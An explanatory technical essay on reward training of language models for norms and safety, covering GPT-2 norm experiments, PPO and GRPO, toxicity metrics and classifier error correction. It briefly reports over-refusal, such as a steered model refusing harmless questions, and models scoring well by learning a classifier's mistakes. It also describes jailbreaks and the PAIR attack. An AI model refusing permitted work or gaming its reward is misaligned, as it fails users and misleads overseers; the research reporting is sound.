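Here wₜ is the target word at position t, and L is low when the model gives the target words high probabilities. In the October version, the penalty multiplies this quantity. Leaving out the details of how Peng and colleagues build the multiplier, the loss has the form

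loss = c × L, with a larger c for a non-normative continuation

The reward's effect depends on what the target words are. Peng and colleagues call them the "ground truth". In ordinary training, this means the word that came next in the corpus, but they don't define the term for text that the model has sampled.

If the target words are the model's own samples, as in a standard policy gradient, lowering L makes the sampled text more likely. A larger c strengthens this effect, so the punished sentences gain the most probability. In the clerk example, if the insult has a multiplier of 2 and the other two continuations have a multiplier of 1, one exact step of size 1 raises the insult's probability from 30% to about 37.4%. The logits move by the same amounts as in the correct step, but in the opposite direction.

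For the punishment to work on sampled words, the multiplier for a non-normative sentence would have to be negative, or the loss would have to weight each sentence by its advantage:

loss = −(r − b) × log π(y)

With a baseline of 0.7, this loss falls when an insult becomes less likely and when a kind act becomes more likely.

The January 2020 version has a different problem. It adds a constant penalty to the word loss, so a bad sentence with a word loss of 3.2 and a penalty of 1 has a total loss of 4.2. But the gradient of a constant is zero, so the weights change exactly as they would have without the penalty. The average penalty over many samples does depend on the weights, because the weights determine how often the model writes bad sentences. The policy gradient accounts for this dependence by multiplying the reward by ∇log π(y), while adding the penalty to the loss of a finished sample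 ignores it.

The target words could instead come from the corpus, for example from the sentence that follows the prompt there. A bad continuation would then make the model imitate the corpus more strongly at that point. This might well reduce non-normative text if the corpus is milder than GPT-2's continuation. But it would not be reinforcement learning in the usual sense, because training would change the probability of a different text from the one classified. Science-fiction plots also contain plenty of violence, and the procedure doesn't check whether the imitated sentence is normative.

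Peng and colleagues report that non-normative text fell by 27% to 61%, depending on the dataset, so their program probably didn't reward bad sentences the way the October formula would with sampled targets. More likely, the printed equations simplify or misstate what the program did. Similar mistakes also happen in code, as when Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of their reward. Peng and colleagues also don't give a value for ρ, a constant in their equations, so anyone repeating the training from the paper alone would have to guess it.

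Released code would settle the question, but neither Peng and colleagues' paper nor its conference record links to any, and no public repository for the experiments seems to exist.

A run with the penalty set to zero would also help. It would use the same sampling and the same number of updates, but the classifier's labels would have no effect, so any remaining fall in non-normative text would have to come from the extra training. Peng and colleagues report no such run. Their baseline is GPT-2 after domain fine-tuning only, which had neither the penalty nor the updates of the reward stage. Comparing it with the final model shows whether the whole procedure changed the text, but not how much the normative classifier contributed. The missing run matters more than it normally would because the published formulas do not explain why the penalty should work.

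### A learned reward and a measured leash

Ziegler and colleagues had already published a method with clearer mathematics in 2019, along with code and some of their human labels. The public code works only with a smaller model than the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 in their main experiments, but readers can still use it to check how the update uses the reward.

Their reward model, which learns from people's choices among four continuations, is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its estimate of the chance that people pick continuation b is

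e^(r(b)) / (e^(r(0)) + e^(r(1)) + e^(r(2)) + e^(r(3)))

If one continuation scores 2 and the others score 0, this gives the first a probability of 71%. The loss printed in the paper lacks a minus sign, so minimising it as written would teach the reward model to give low scores to the continuations people chose. The intention is obvious and the code is public, so the error does little harm. But it shows that readers can't rely much on a single printed formula when the code isn't available to check, as with the GPT-2 norm experiments.

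Unlike a yes-or-no label, the learned reward has no fixed maximum, and a slightly more cheerful continuation can always score slightly higher. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled it so that the original model's text had an average score of 0 and a variance of 1. They then subtracted the KL penalty from the score of each continuation:

R = r − β log(π(y) / p(y))

A continuation that has become ten times as likely as it was under the original model loses 2.3β from its score. Text that the original model would almost never have written therefore needs a high reward to be reinforced.

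They give three reasons for the penalty. First, it keeps the model's output varied. Second, it prevents the model from moving into kinds of text absent from the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores may be meaningless. Third, in their tasks, labellers judged only the style, so the penalty was the part of the objective that kept the text coherent and on topic. The third reason would also apply to norms, because a classifier that judges whether an action is acceptable doesn't assess whether the sentence follows from the previous one.

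Runs with the same β sometimes ended up at very different KL divergences from the original model. Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target KL and adjusted β automatically, raising it when the KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below. Each adjustment changed β by at most 2%. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive tone, or about 0.25 and 0.4 nats per token over the 24-token continuations. Ten nats is a large change, about the same as raising an outcome's probability from 1 in 22,000 under the original model to certainty.

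Ziegler and colleagues changed the weights with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that makes several updates from one batch of samples. They went over each batch of 1,024 continuations four times. After the first update, the samples no longer come from the current model, and repeated updates on them could change it too much. To limit this, PPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the sample was drawn. Once a token that should be reinforced has become, for example, 1.2 times as likely, making it even more likely brings no further benefit within that batch.

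PPO limits how much the model changes in each round of updates, but many small changes can still add up to a large one. PPO therefore does not replace the KL penalty, which applies to the total distance from the original model.

Real training may not reach the optimum given by the formula. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with an artificial reward, the score of a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews. They used a known reward so that they could estimate the optimum by sampling. After two million continuations, the trained model's reward was still clearly below the best possible reward at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap. Allowing a larger KL raised the reward further, but the text became less natural.

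Results with the same classifier point to a risk for norm training. Ziegler and colleagues compared a model trained on its scores with one trained on 5,000 human comparisons, and people preferred the second in 77% of cases. Both rewards measured something that could pass for positive sentiment, and policy training worked with both. But a good product review is different from a happy passage in a novel, and the model optimised the scores it was given. The normative classifier had learned from labels in its own genre, so the mismatch was probably smaller in its case.

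Labellers saw only continuations with a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, cut off at that full stop. During training, any continuation without a full stop in that range got a fixed reward of −1, which gave the model a reason to finish its sentence. In the 2020 norm experiments, the program instead cut the text at the first punctuation mark.

### Spreading the reward over words

A single reward at the end of a sentence doesn't show which words earned it. If the model writes "The clerk picked up the papers and threw them in the river", only the ending deserves a penalty, but the basic policy gradient applies the same penalty to every word. The model can still learn to avoid only the ending, given enough samples in which the clerk picks up the papers and hands them back.

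In *Aligning Generative Language Models with Human Values* (2022), Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried to speed this up with a method called SENSEI. It adds a second small output layer, called the critic, to GPT-2 to estimate the expected reward after each word. For the sentence above, a good critic might estimate 0.8 after "papers" and 0.1 after "river". During training, each word gets a weight that combines the critic's estimates for the words after it, with estimates further ahead counting less. Training then makes the actor, the part of the model that chooses words, more likely to choose words with high weights. The critic learns by comparing its estimates with the finished text's reward minus a KL penalty.

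The final reward also comes from a classifier, as in the norm experiments, but this one was trained on far more text. Liu and colleagues used three datasets of 10,000 to about 25,000 examples, covering moral and immoral actions in short stories, reasonable and unreasonable responses to everyday duties, and toxic and non-toxic continuations. Reward training, including generating and scoring the samples, took only 27 to 76 minutes on four graphics cards.

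The critic appears to help. On the short stories, the classifier accepted 93.5% of SENSEI's output, 87.4% when Liu and colleagues removed the critic, and 55.8% for GPT-2 with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The critic helped most on everyday duties, where it raised acceptance from 79.8% to 93.1%. But the same classifier supplied the reward and judged the output, so some of the gain may come from learning the classifier's mistakes. On the short stories, removing the critic also lowered perplexity and brought the text closer to the human-written examples.

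Human raters saw much smaller differences. On a seven-point scale, they gave SENSEI's stories 5.25 for agreement with moral values, compared with 4.77 for ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on only the moral examples, with no reward, reached 5.22. The raters did not score the version without the critic, so there is little evidence that spreading the reward over words makes an improvement people would notice.

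SENSEI also measures distance from the original model differently. Its KL term, KL(p, π), runs from the original model to the trained one. It becomes very large when the trained model almost never writes something that the original wrote often, which makes common text harder to eliminate. In the clerk example, switching to this form at β = 0.5 would leave the insult at about 10.8% instead of 5.5%, and removing the insult entirely would make the penalty infinite. The form that Ziegler and colleagues used seems better for norm training, which aims to make some common text rare.

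### Comparing continuations of the same prompt

A critic is another network output to train, and its estimates are poor early in training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) avoids using a critic by sampling several continuations of the same prompt and taking their average reward as the baseline. This baseline is like the 0.7 in the clerk example, except that it is averaged over only a few samples.

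Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, used GRPO to train models with seven and eight billion parameters to rewrite insulting posts politely. For each post, the model writes several versions. A BERT classifier estimates the probability that a version is non-toxic, and a second model measures how much of the original meaning survives. The reward is a weighted sum of the two. The advantage of version y is then

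A(y) = (r(y) − group mean) / group standard deviation

and every token in the version gets the same advantage. The rest of the procedure resembles PPO with a KL penalty: a limit on how far a token's probability can move, and a cost for drifting from the model that existed before reward training.

If a binary normative label marks three of four continuations as acceptable, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The acceptable continuations get advantages of +0.58 and the unacceptable one gets −1.73. If all four are acceptable, every reward equals the mean, so the reward doesn't make any continuation more or less likely. The same happens if all four are unacceptable, because GRPO uses only the differences in reward within the group. If the loss includes a KL penalty, that penalty still pulls the model back towards its starting point in both cases.

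This problem gets worse as training succeeds. With eight samples per prompt and a 30% chance of an insult in each, about 6% of groups have identical rewards. When the chance of an insult falls to 5.5%, about 64% of groups do, and at 1%, about 92% do. Most of the computing time then teaches the model nothing about norms. Larger groups, prompts that still provoke bad continuations, and a finer reward all help. For example, a score that rates a stabbing as worse than a shove can rank two continuations even when both are non-normative.

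Yu and colleagues use this problem to explain why training on fewer human-written rewrites before GRPO gave better results. Using 20% of the rewrites led to a combined score for politeness, meaning and fluency of 69.6, compared with 67.3 for both 30% and 40%. They suggest that with more examples the model memorised good answers, so that all the answers in a group were equally good and it learned nothing from them. This doesn't fit their reward very well, because the reward is continuous and two different rewrites will hardly ever score exactly the same. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences. Two versions with rewards of 1.50 and 1.51 get the same advantages as two with rewards of 0 and 1, so a group of nearly equal answers produces full-sized updates based on what may be noise in the scorer. Those updates could also hurt the results, or the gap may be due to chance,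 since it is about two points and seems to come from single runs.

In the same experiments, GRPO worked better when the model was first trained on examples. Llama 3.1 scored 30.2 on the combined measure before any training, 52.7 after GRPO alone, and 67.6 after training on examples followed by GRPO. Part of the reason is that Llama's developers had already trained it to refuse some requests, and it often declined to rewrite the insults. It refused 278 of 671 test posts at the start and 99 after GRPO alone. GPT-2 did not tend to refuse in the 2020 experiments, but its domain fine-tuning served a similar purpose, since a reward can only reinforce the kinds of text that the model already writes.

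## How the shift is measured, and what the GPT-2 experiments found

A rising reward shows only that the model's text scores better with the classifier that supplies the reward. To find out whether the model writes less non-normative text, researchers sample continuations before and after training and compare them on several measures. Each measure can improve without the text getting better.

### The share of flagged sentences

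The simplest measure is the percentage of continuations that a classifier labels non-normative. Scoring a sentence takes little compute, so the sample can be large. With 1,000 sentences and a share of about one third, the margin of error is about three percentage points. The share depends heavily on the prompts, since a war story leads to more violence than a school story, so it means little without a comparison on the same prompts. It also ignores severity, so it would stay the same if a model replaced every murder with a shove.

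A more serious weakness is that the same classifier has often supplied the reward too, as in the 2020 norm experiments, so a model can score better by learning the classifier's mistakes. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar circularity in toxicity research, where researchers have used Perspective to filter pretraining text, label training examples for other systems, and then grade the results. Grading with Perspective doesn't reveal its filtering mistakes because it makes the same mistakes again.

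Human raters avoid this circularity, and their judgements are also closer to the definition of a norm, which depends on what people approve of. For science fiction, Peng and colleagues hired 50 crowd workers to label about 300 sentences from each of two models, with at least four people judging each sentence. This single comparison took about 2,400 judgements, more than half the number used to produce the classifier's science-fiction labels.

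Human ratings are also imperfect, because raters disagree. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), at least three people judged whether each continuation was toxic. Their agreement on text from the standard model was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Reporting ratings as a single percentage doesn't show how many sentences the raters disagreed on.

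Successful training also makes bad text rare, so a small random sample may contain very little of it. To address this, Welbl and colleagues showed raters extra continuations with high automatic scores, then gave these less weight in the average to compensate. They also asked raters whether each text was grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with its prompt, which a question about norms alone would not reveal.

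### Perplexity and diversity

Perplexity is the usual check on whether training has damaged the model's language. It is calculated from the mean word loss:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log π(wₜ | earlier words))

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The standard model that Welbl and colleagues trained had a loss of 2.40 per token on held-out web text, which is a perplexity of about 11.

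Researchers use the formula either to measure how well the trained model predicts text written by people or to score the trained model's own output with another model, such as the original one. The earlier example of the clerk shows how different the results can be. Suppose each continuation is a single word, and human writers choose helping, insulting and walking away in the same proportions as the original model (50%, 30% and 20%).

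| | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity of its own text, scored by the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| After reward training with β = 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| A model that always writes that the clerk helps | infinite | 2.0 |

In these experiments, reward training raises perplexity on human text only because the trained model assigns lower probability to the insults, as intended. When the original model scores the outputs, perplexity is slightly lower after training than before, and lowest for the model that gives only one reply. Low perplexity can therefore mean that the text is good or that it is monotonous.

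A fairer test measures perplexity only on normative human text. In the example, this perplexity falls from 2.6 to 1.9 because the trained model puts more probability on the acceptable continuations. A rise would be harder to explain as an effect of the intended shift. Welbl and colleagues found that their methods for reducing toxicity made models worse at predicting ordinary text, particularly text about and by marginalised groups.

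Diversity has to be measured separately. A common method divides the number of different pairs of neighbouring words by the total number of pairs. Ten copies of "They went home" contain 20 pairs but only two different ones, which gives 0.1. Random words would score close to 1, so this measure is useful only alongside a check on fluency. The score also falls as a sample gets longer, because common pairs recur, so the samples being compared should be the same length. Each prompt also needs several continuations, since a model with one fixed reply per prompt can still look varied across prompts.

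Peng and colleagues report no measure of diversity for their GPT-2 models' output, so some of the fall in non-normative text could have come from the models repeating a few safe sentences.

### Expected maximum toxicity

An average can hide rare but very bad text. Gehman and colleagues therefore measured the worst of several continuations. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual version of their test, gives the formula explicitly. If t is the toxicity score of a continuation, from 0 to 1, then

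expected maximum toxicity = average over prompts of max(t₁, t₂, …, t_k)

where k is the number of continuations sampled for each prompt. With k = 25, Gehman and colleagues found values of 0.51 for GPT-2 on harmless openings and 0.75 on toxic ones. They reported it together with the toxicity probability, the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. The 48% figure for GPT-2 given earlier is a toxicity probability.

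Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both rise with the number of samples. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 for 25 texts and 0.65 for 100. If each continuation has a 1% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in k samples is 1 − 0.99^k, or 22% for 25 samples and 63% for 100. A toxicity probability of 48% over 25 samples could come from a model with a 2.6% chance of writing something toxic in each continuation, if every prompt is equally risky. The average rate is higher if a few prompts produce most of the toxic text. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* samples ten continuations and lets them run to 512 tokens instead of 20, so its scores are not comparable with those from the original test.

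Welbl and colleagues point out that the 20-token limit often leaves too little text to judge and can cut a word off in the middle, leaving a fragment that looks like a swear word. One such fragment among 25 continuations can determine the maximum score. More generally, taking the highest of many scores tends to pick out the detector's false alarms. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's labels with their own and found 88% agreement on web documents but only 80% on text from GPT-2.

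The measure's name is also misleading, because Perspective's score estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how toxic it is. As Welbl and colleagues note, a text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily more toxic than one that scores 0.5.

Researchers disagree about whether the score can be used as a probability. Gehman and colleagues treat it as one because its makers adjusted it to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that this adjustment used a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. If so, a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity only in collections where half the texts are toxic. In a collection like GPT-2's training data, where about 4.3% of documents are toxic, the same score would mean a chance of about 9%.

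For norms, the larger gap is that expected maximum toxicity, like any measure based on a toxicity detector, says little about what characters do.

### The closure of the Perspective API

Perspective is still running in October 2026, but Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs it, stopped accepting new access requests after February. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stop after 31 December 2026, and users will get no direct help moving to another tool.

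Many published results depend on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter pretraining data. After the closure, nobody will be able to score a new model's text with the same tool, so RealToxicityPrompts results from 2027 on will not be directly comparable with older ones.

The comparisons were already unreliable, because Jigsaw retrained the underlying model several times without always telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) resubmitted the RealToxicityPrompts openings in February 2023. The number counted as toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was identical. They describe this as a 49% reduction, but the two counts give 46%.

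The change also affected rankings. HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models, had scored its 37 models at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved text, the measured share of toxic text changed for 13 models, and one of OpenAI's models rose from 35th place to 23rd. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, though its output was the same. A researcher who compared a new method's fresh scores with UDDIA's published ones would have credited the new method with an improvement that came from the change in the detector.

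Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the generated text with the date it was scored, and scoring old and new text together in any comparison. After this year, scoring them together will require a detector other than Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can check how a replacement's scores differ. The archive can't supply Perspective scores for text that hasn't been generated yet.

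No replacement for Perspective is fully satisfactory. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change while its name stays the same, as Perspective did. Models such as Llama Guard accept a written definition of what to flag, but the result depends on a prompt that researchers may not publish. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels where possible and reporting them alongside results from a fixed version of an open model. The 2020 norm experiments used human raters and a separate classifier, so their results do not depend on Perspective.

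### The 2020 results

Peng and colleagues tested their method on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters and is tiny by 2026 standards. Their main results are therefore mostly of historical interest, but they remain the most direct test of reward training on norms in stories. The table gives the share of continuations that human raters called non-normative. "Before" is GPT-2 with only ordinary fine-tuning on the genre, and "after" is the same model following the reward stage.

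| | Before | After | Relative reduction | Counts that fit | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCstories (everyday life) | 58.5% | 22.6% | 61% | 31 of 53, 12 of 53 | 3.8 |
| *Plotto* (1920s plots) | 72.9% | 53.1% | 27% | 35 of 48, 26 of 49 | 2.0 |
| Science fiction | 26.6% | 18.3% | 31% | 80 of 301, 55 of 301 | 2.4 |

The "27-61%" reduction in non-normative text reported in the abstract is relative. Its share fell by 36 percentage points for ROCstories, 20 for *Plotto* and 8 for science fiction. After training on *Plotto*, more than half of the sentences were still non-normative.

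Peng and colleagues also report that the normative classifier was 81% to 90% accurate against human judgements of generated sentences. The exact figures, 81.25% and 90.57%, match 39 of 48 sentences and 48 of 53, so they probably come from *Plotto* and ROCstories. With so few sentences, the 95% intervals are wide, running from about 68% to 90% and from about 80% to 96%.

Agreement also looks better when one label is much more common. On science fiction, the classifier agreed with raters 82.11% of the time, but raters called only 26.6% of the untrained model's sentences non-normative, so a program that labeled every sentence normative would have agreed with them 73% of the time. On human-written science fiction, the classifier had been correct on 87.4% of sentences. Peng and colleagues considered the difference unimportant because it was not statistically significant, but it amounts to 18 errors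 per 100 sentences instead of 13.

In a second experiment, reported in the January 2020 version of the paper, Peng and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 for avoiding negative sentiment. The reward came from SentiWordNet, the dictionary of positive and negative words. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 500 sentences from *Plotto* and then applied the reward for seven rounds. With 80 *Plotto* sentences as prompts, the average negativity score fell 23%, from 0.302 to 0.233. With single words such as "He" or "She" as prompts, it fell 9%, from 0.193 to 0.176.

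These scores come from the dictionary that supplied the reward, and no human rated the sentences. SentiWordNet also scores words separately, so "the doctor was cruel" and "the doctor was not cruel" should get similar scores. The experiment shows that the training can lower the score it is given, but not that readers would find the text more positive. Peng and colleagues also tried the method on toxic language, but the evidence of an effect was weaker.

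### Whether chance could explain the drops

Some of the human evaluations used only about 50 sentences per model, so a few sentences could change the result considerably. A standard test for two proportions asks how large the observed drop is compared with the random variation to be expected if training had done nothing:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares before and after, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences, and p is the share in both samples combined. For science fiction, p is 135 out of 602, or 22.4%. The drop is 8.3 points and the expected variation is 3.4 points, so z is 2.4. If training had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 1.5% of the time.

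If training had no effect, a difference as large as the one for ROCstories (z = 3.8) would occur about 0.02% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. *Plotto* is borderline, with a z of 2.0 and a probability of about 4%, which a standard correction for small samples raises to 7%. For the toxicity run with balanced data, z is only about 0.9, and a difference that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time.

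The sizes of the drops are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of 18 to 53 percentage points for ROCstories, 1 to 39 for *Plotto* and 2 to 15 for science fiction. The method could therefore have removed most of the non-normative text in *Plotto* or almost none.

The counts used here are reconstructed from the published percentages. The test also assumes that the sentences are independent, which isn't quite right because each rater judged many sentences, and an unusually strict rater affects every sentence they judged. In the science-fiction experiment, both models also continued the same prompts. If a violent prompt tends to make both models write violent text, comparing them prompt by prompt would probably give stronger evidence, but Peng and colleagues did not publish the paired labels needed to do this.

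For science fiction, the researchers trained three models with the reward, compared them using the classifier, and sent only the best one to human raters. This selection could make the reward look more effective than it typically is. With four comparisons, counting the toxicity run, a cautious reader might also require a p-value below 0.0125 for each, and only the ROCstories result would meet that threshold.

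None of these calculations accounts for variation between training runs. A second run with different random samples could produce a better or a worse model, and rating more sentences from the first model would not reveal this. A significant drop also does not prove that the normative classifier caused it, since no run set the penalty to zero.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

On science fiction, the share of text that the classifier flagged as non-normative fell from 35.1% to 15.7% after training, a relative reduction of 55%. The share that human raters flagged fell by only 31%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the classifier may overestimate non-normativity. That would explain why it flagged a larger share than the raters did before training, but not why its share fell so much more.

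If the classifier's error rates are known, its share can be corrected. Let θ be the true share of non-normative sentences, q₁ the probability that the classifier flags a non-normative sentence, and q₀ the probability that it accepts a normative one. The share it flags is then

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

The first part counts correct flags and the second counts false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

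Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade text.

Applied to science fiction, the agreement of 82.11% combines both kinds of error, so suppose that q₀ and q₁ are both 0.8211. Before reward training, the corrected share is

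(0.351 + 0.8211 − 1) / (0.8211 + 0.8211 − 1) = 0.1721 / 0.6422 = 26.8%

This is almost exactly the 26.6% that human raters found. The raters' share, the classifier's share and the agreement between them also support the assumption of equal error rates, because together they imply values of about 0.82 for both.

The correction makes the estimate less precise because the error rates are uncertain. If the error rates come from 300 sentences, about 80 of them non-normative, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. The uncorrected share from 1,000 sentences has a margin of only three points, but it is biased.

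After reward training, the same calculation gives

(0.157 + 0.8211 − 1) / 0.6422 = −3.4%

A negative share is impossible, and even the upper end of its margin, about 5%, is far below the 18.3% that people found, so the error rates measured before training evidently no longer applied. If they had stayed constant, the classifier would have understated the improvement, because each change in the true share is multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1, or 0.64 here. A true drop of 8.3 points would have appeared as a drop of about 5.3 points in the classifier's share, but that share fell by 19.4 points.

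The classifier's 15.7% and the raters' 18.3% can be reconciled only if the classifier's error rates changed considerably. If it still caught 82% of non-normative sentences, its false-alarm rate must have fallen from 18% to about 1%. If its false-alarm rate stayed at 18%, it must have caught only about 6% of them. The actual rates may lie anywhere between these extremes. A plausible reason for the change is that training favours whatever sentences the classifier accepts, including those it accepts by mistake.

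Chance alone is unlikely to explain the mismatch between the classifier and the human raters, though it could explain some of it, since the classifier's shares come from 1,000 sentences and the raters' from about 300. The classifier's share was 8.5 points above the raters' before training and 2.6 points below it afterwards. If the samples are treated as independent, this 11-point change has a standard error of about four points.

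Lee and colleagues argue that the correction still works when the test text differs from the text used to measure the error rates, as long as the errors depend only on whether a text is truly good or bad. Reward training may break this condition. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when researchers measure a judge's errors on one model and reuse them for another. The correction divides any mismatch by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which greatly magnifies it when the judge is close to guessing. In the science-fiction example, each point of mismatch in the flagged share becomes about 1.6 points in the corrected share.

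Fiedler tested this on exam questions with known answers, using one language model to judge the answers of two others. In biology, one judge's q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Reusing the error rates in that subject could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In a simulation with a weak judge whose quality differed greatly between models, the corrected comparison was less accurate than the raw one.

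The remedy is to have people label some sentences from each model and measure the classifier's errors separately. Fiedler also recommends a different estimator, PPI++, for comparisons of this kind:

estimate = share flagged by people + λ × (share flagged by the classifier in a large sample − share it flagged in the sentences that people labelled)

λ is a weight chosen to reduce random variation. The estimate starts from human ratings of the model in question, and the classifier only adjusts for ways in which the rated sentences differ from the larger sample. It therefore depends much less on the assumption that the classifier makes the same mistakes on both models. In Fiedler's simulations its confidence intervals stayed close to their stated reliability even when the judge's quality varied between models.

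Peng and colleagues had human ratings for both GPT-2 models, so they could have calculated the classifier's error rate on each model's output without collecting new labels. Without those error rates, the 31% reduction found by human raters is the better estimate for science fiction, and the 55% reduction found by the classifier mainly shows how well training improved the classifier's scores.

### Sentiment and norms

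Sentiment scores would be a convenient replacement for norm labels in an evaluation because they are easy to obtain. To test how often the two agree, Peng and colleagues used both SentiWordNet and the normative classifier to label 300 science-fiction sentences written by people and 300 generated by the reward-trained GPT-2. They counted a match if a normative sentence had positive or neutral sentiment, or a non-normative sentence had negative sentiment.

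The sentiment and normative labels matched in 53.1% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. This doesn't establish that sentiment and norms are unrelated, because both labels came from imperfect tools. If the normative classifier has an 18% error rate and its errors are unrelated to sentiment, correcting for them lowers the rate of conflict from 46.9% to about 45%. Errors by SentiWordNet would also push the rate towards half, and nobody measured how many it made on these sentences. A better sentiment classifier might reveal a closer connection.

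Many of the conflicts are probably real, though, as with Lyste, who frees the farmers and then orders his men to open fire. A fall in negative sentiment is therefore weak evidence that a model describes better conduct. The model could produce the same fall by describing the same crimes in a more cheerful tone.

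## How little reward data later models need

The classifier that scored GPT-2's science fiction needed several hundred labels from that genre before it was much use. Later experiments have trained far larger models to behave safely with rewards that look much simpler. Researchers often explain these results by saying pretraining has already taught the model what is harmful, so the reward only has to connect this knowledge to its behavior. If they are right, a small set of labels should have a much larger effect on a recent model than it did in 2020.

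### Drawing out a distinction or teaching it

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) calls this knowledge "latent safety awareness". It cites other researchers' findings that models can often recognise unsafe text they have written. A model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading, also differ between harmless requests, harmful requests and jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past safety training). These findings suggest that models represent the distinction internally, though they can do so without acting on it.

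The small size of the training signal is another reason to take the claim seriously. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so the roughly 6,000 labels that Zhang and colleagues used carry at most 750 bytes, about as much as a paragraph of text. That is too little to describe in detail what is wrong with requests about poisons, fraud, stalking and malware, so most of the detail must come from pretraining or from the prompts and other models used in training.

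Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, offer more direct evidence. They ran four chat models on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions and compared the activations to find a refusal direction, a list of numbers d. They then added it to the activations h at one layer:

h* = h + d

With this change and no training, the models complied with almost none of the harmful requests in seven test sets, but they also refused 95% to 100% of 805 harmless instructions. When asked who Larry Page is, Llama 3.2 replied that it couldn't give guidance on illegal activities. The direction therefore controls whether the model refuses, regardless of whether the request is harmful. Any knowledge of harm the model has must be stored at least partly elsewhere, and training has to link it to this direction.

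One way to test the claim is to measure how far a small amount of training generalises. A model that has only learned to react to words like "kill" will miss disguised harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. A model that draws on existing knowledge should improve on both kinds of request, including types that were rare in training.

### A reward from one label per prompt

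In AlphaAlign, the model first writes a short assessment of whether a request is safe and then gives its answer. Each training prompt has a label, harmful or harmless. For a response o with final answer y, the safety reward is

R_s = r_f V_f(o) + r_a V_r(y) if the prompt is harmful

R_s = r_f V_f(o) − r_a V_r(y) if the prompt is harmless

V_f is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. V_r is 1 if the answer is a refusal and 0 otherwise. The weights r_f and r_a are fixed. A program detects refusals by searching for about twenty phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". The reward does not assess the model's reasoning about safety.

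With this reward alone, a useless answer to a harmless prompt would earn as much as a good one. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a helpfulness term for harmless prompts. An existing reward model scores several answers to the same prompt, and the program standardises these scores within the group, as GRPO does, to give each answer a score z. The extra reward is

R_h = max(z, 0) if the model answers, and 0 if it refuses

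Suppose both weights are 1 and the model gives four correctly formatted answers to a harmless prompt, with helpfulness scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so only the last answer gets a bonus, of about 1.6. The total rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 2.6, while a refusal would have earned 0. On a harmful prompt, a refusal earns 2 and any other answer earns 1.

The training set contained 1,500 harmful requests, 1,500 more that had been reworded or disguised, and 3,000 harmless instructions. Zhang and colleagues added XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful and harmful ones that resemble them. They report that fewer than 200 training steps brought large improvements. Each step used 16 prompts with eight responses per prompt, so 200 steps use at most 3,200 prompts, about half the set, and 25,600 responses.

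| | Attack success on WildGuardTest | Attack success with PAIR | Harmless look-alikes handled correctly | Change on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 31.6% → 6.4% | 67.7% → 4.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% | +4.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.0% → 2.4% | 10.8% → 0.6% | 88.9% → 91.3% | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.1% → 0.3% | 44.4% → 0.2% | 96.3% → 93.1% | +2.9 |

WildGuardTest mixes plain and disguised harmful requests. PAIR is an attack in which one model keeps rewording a request until the target model complies. GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

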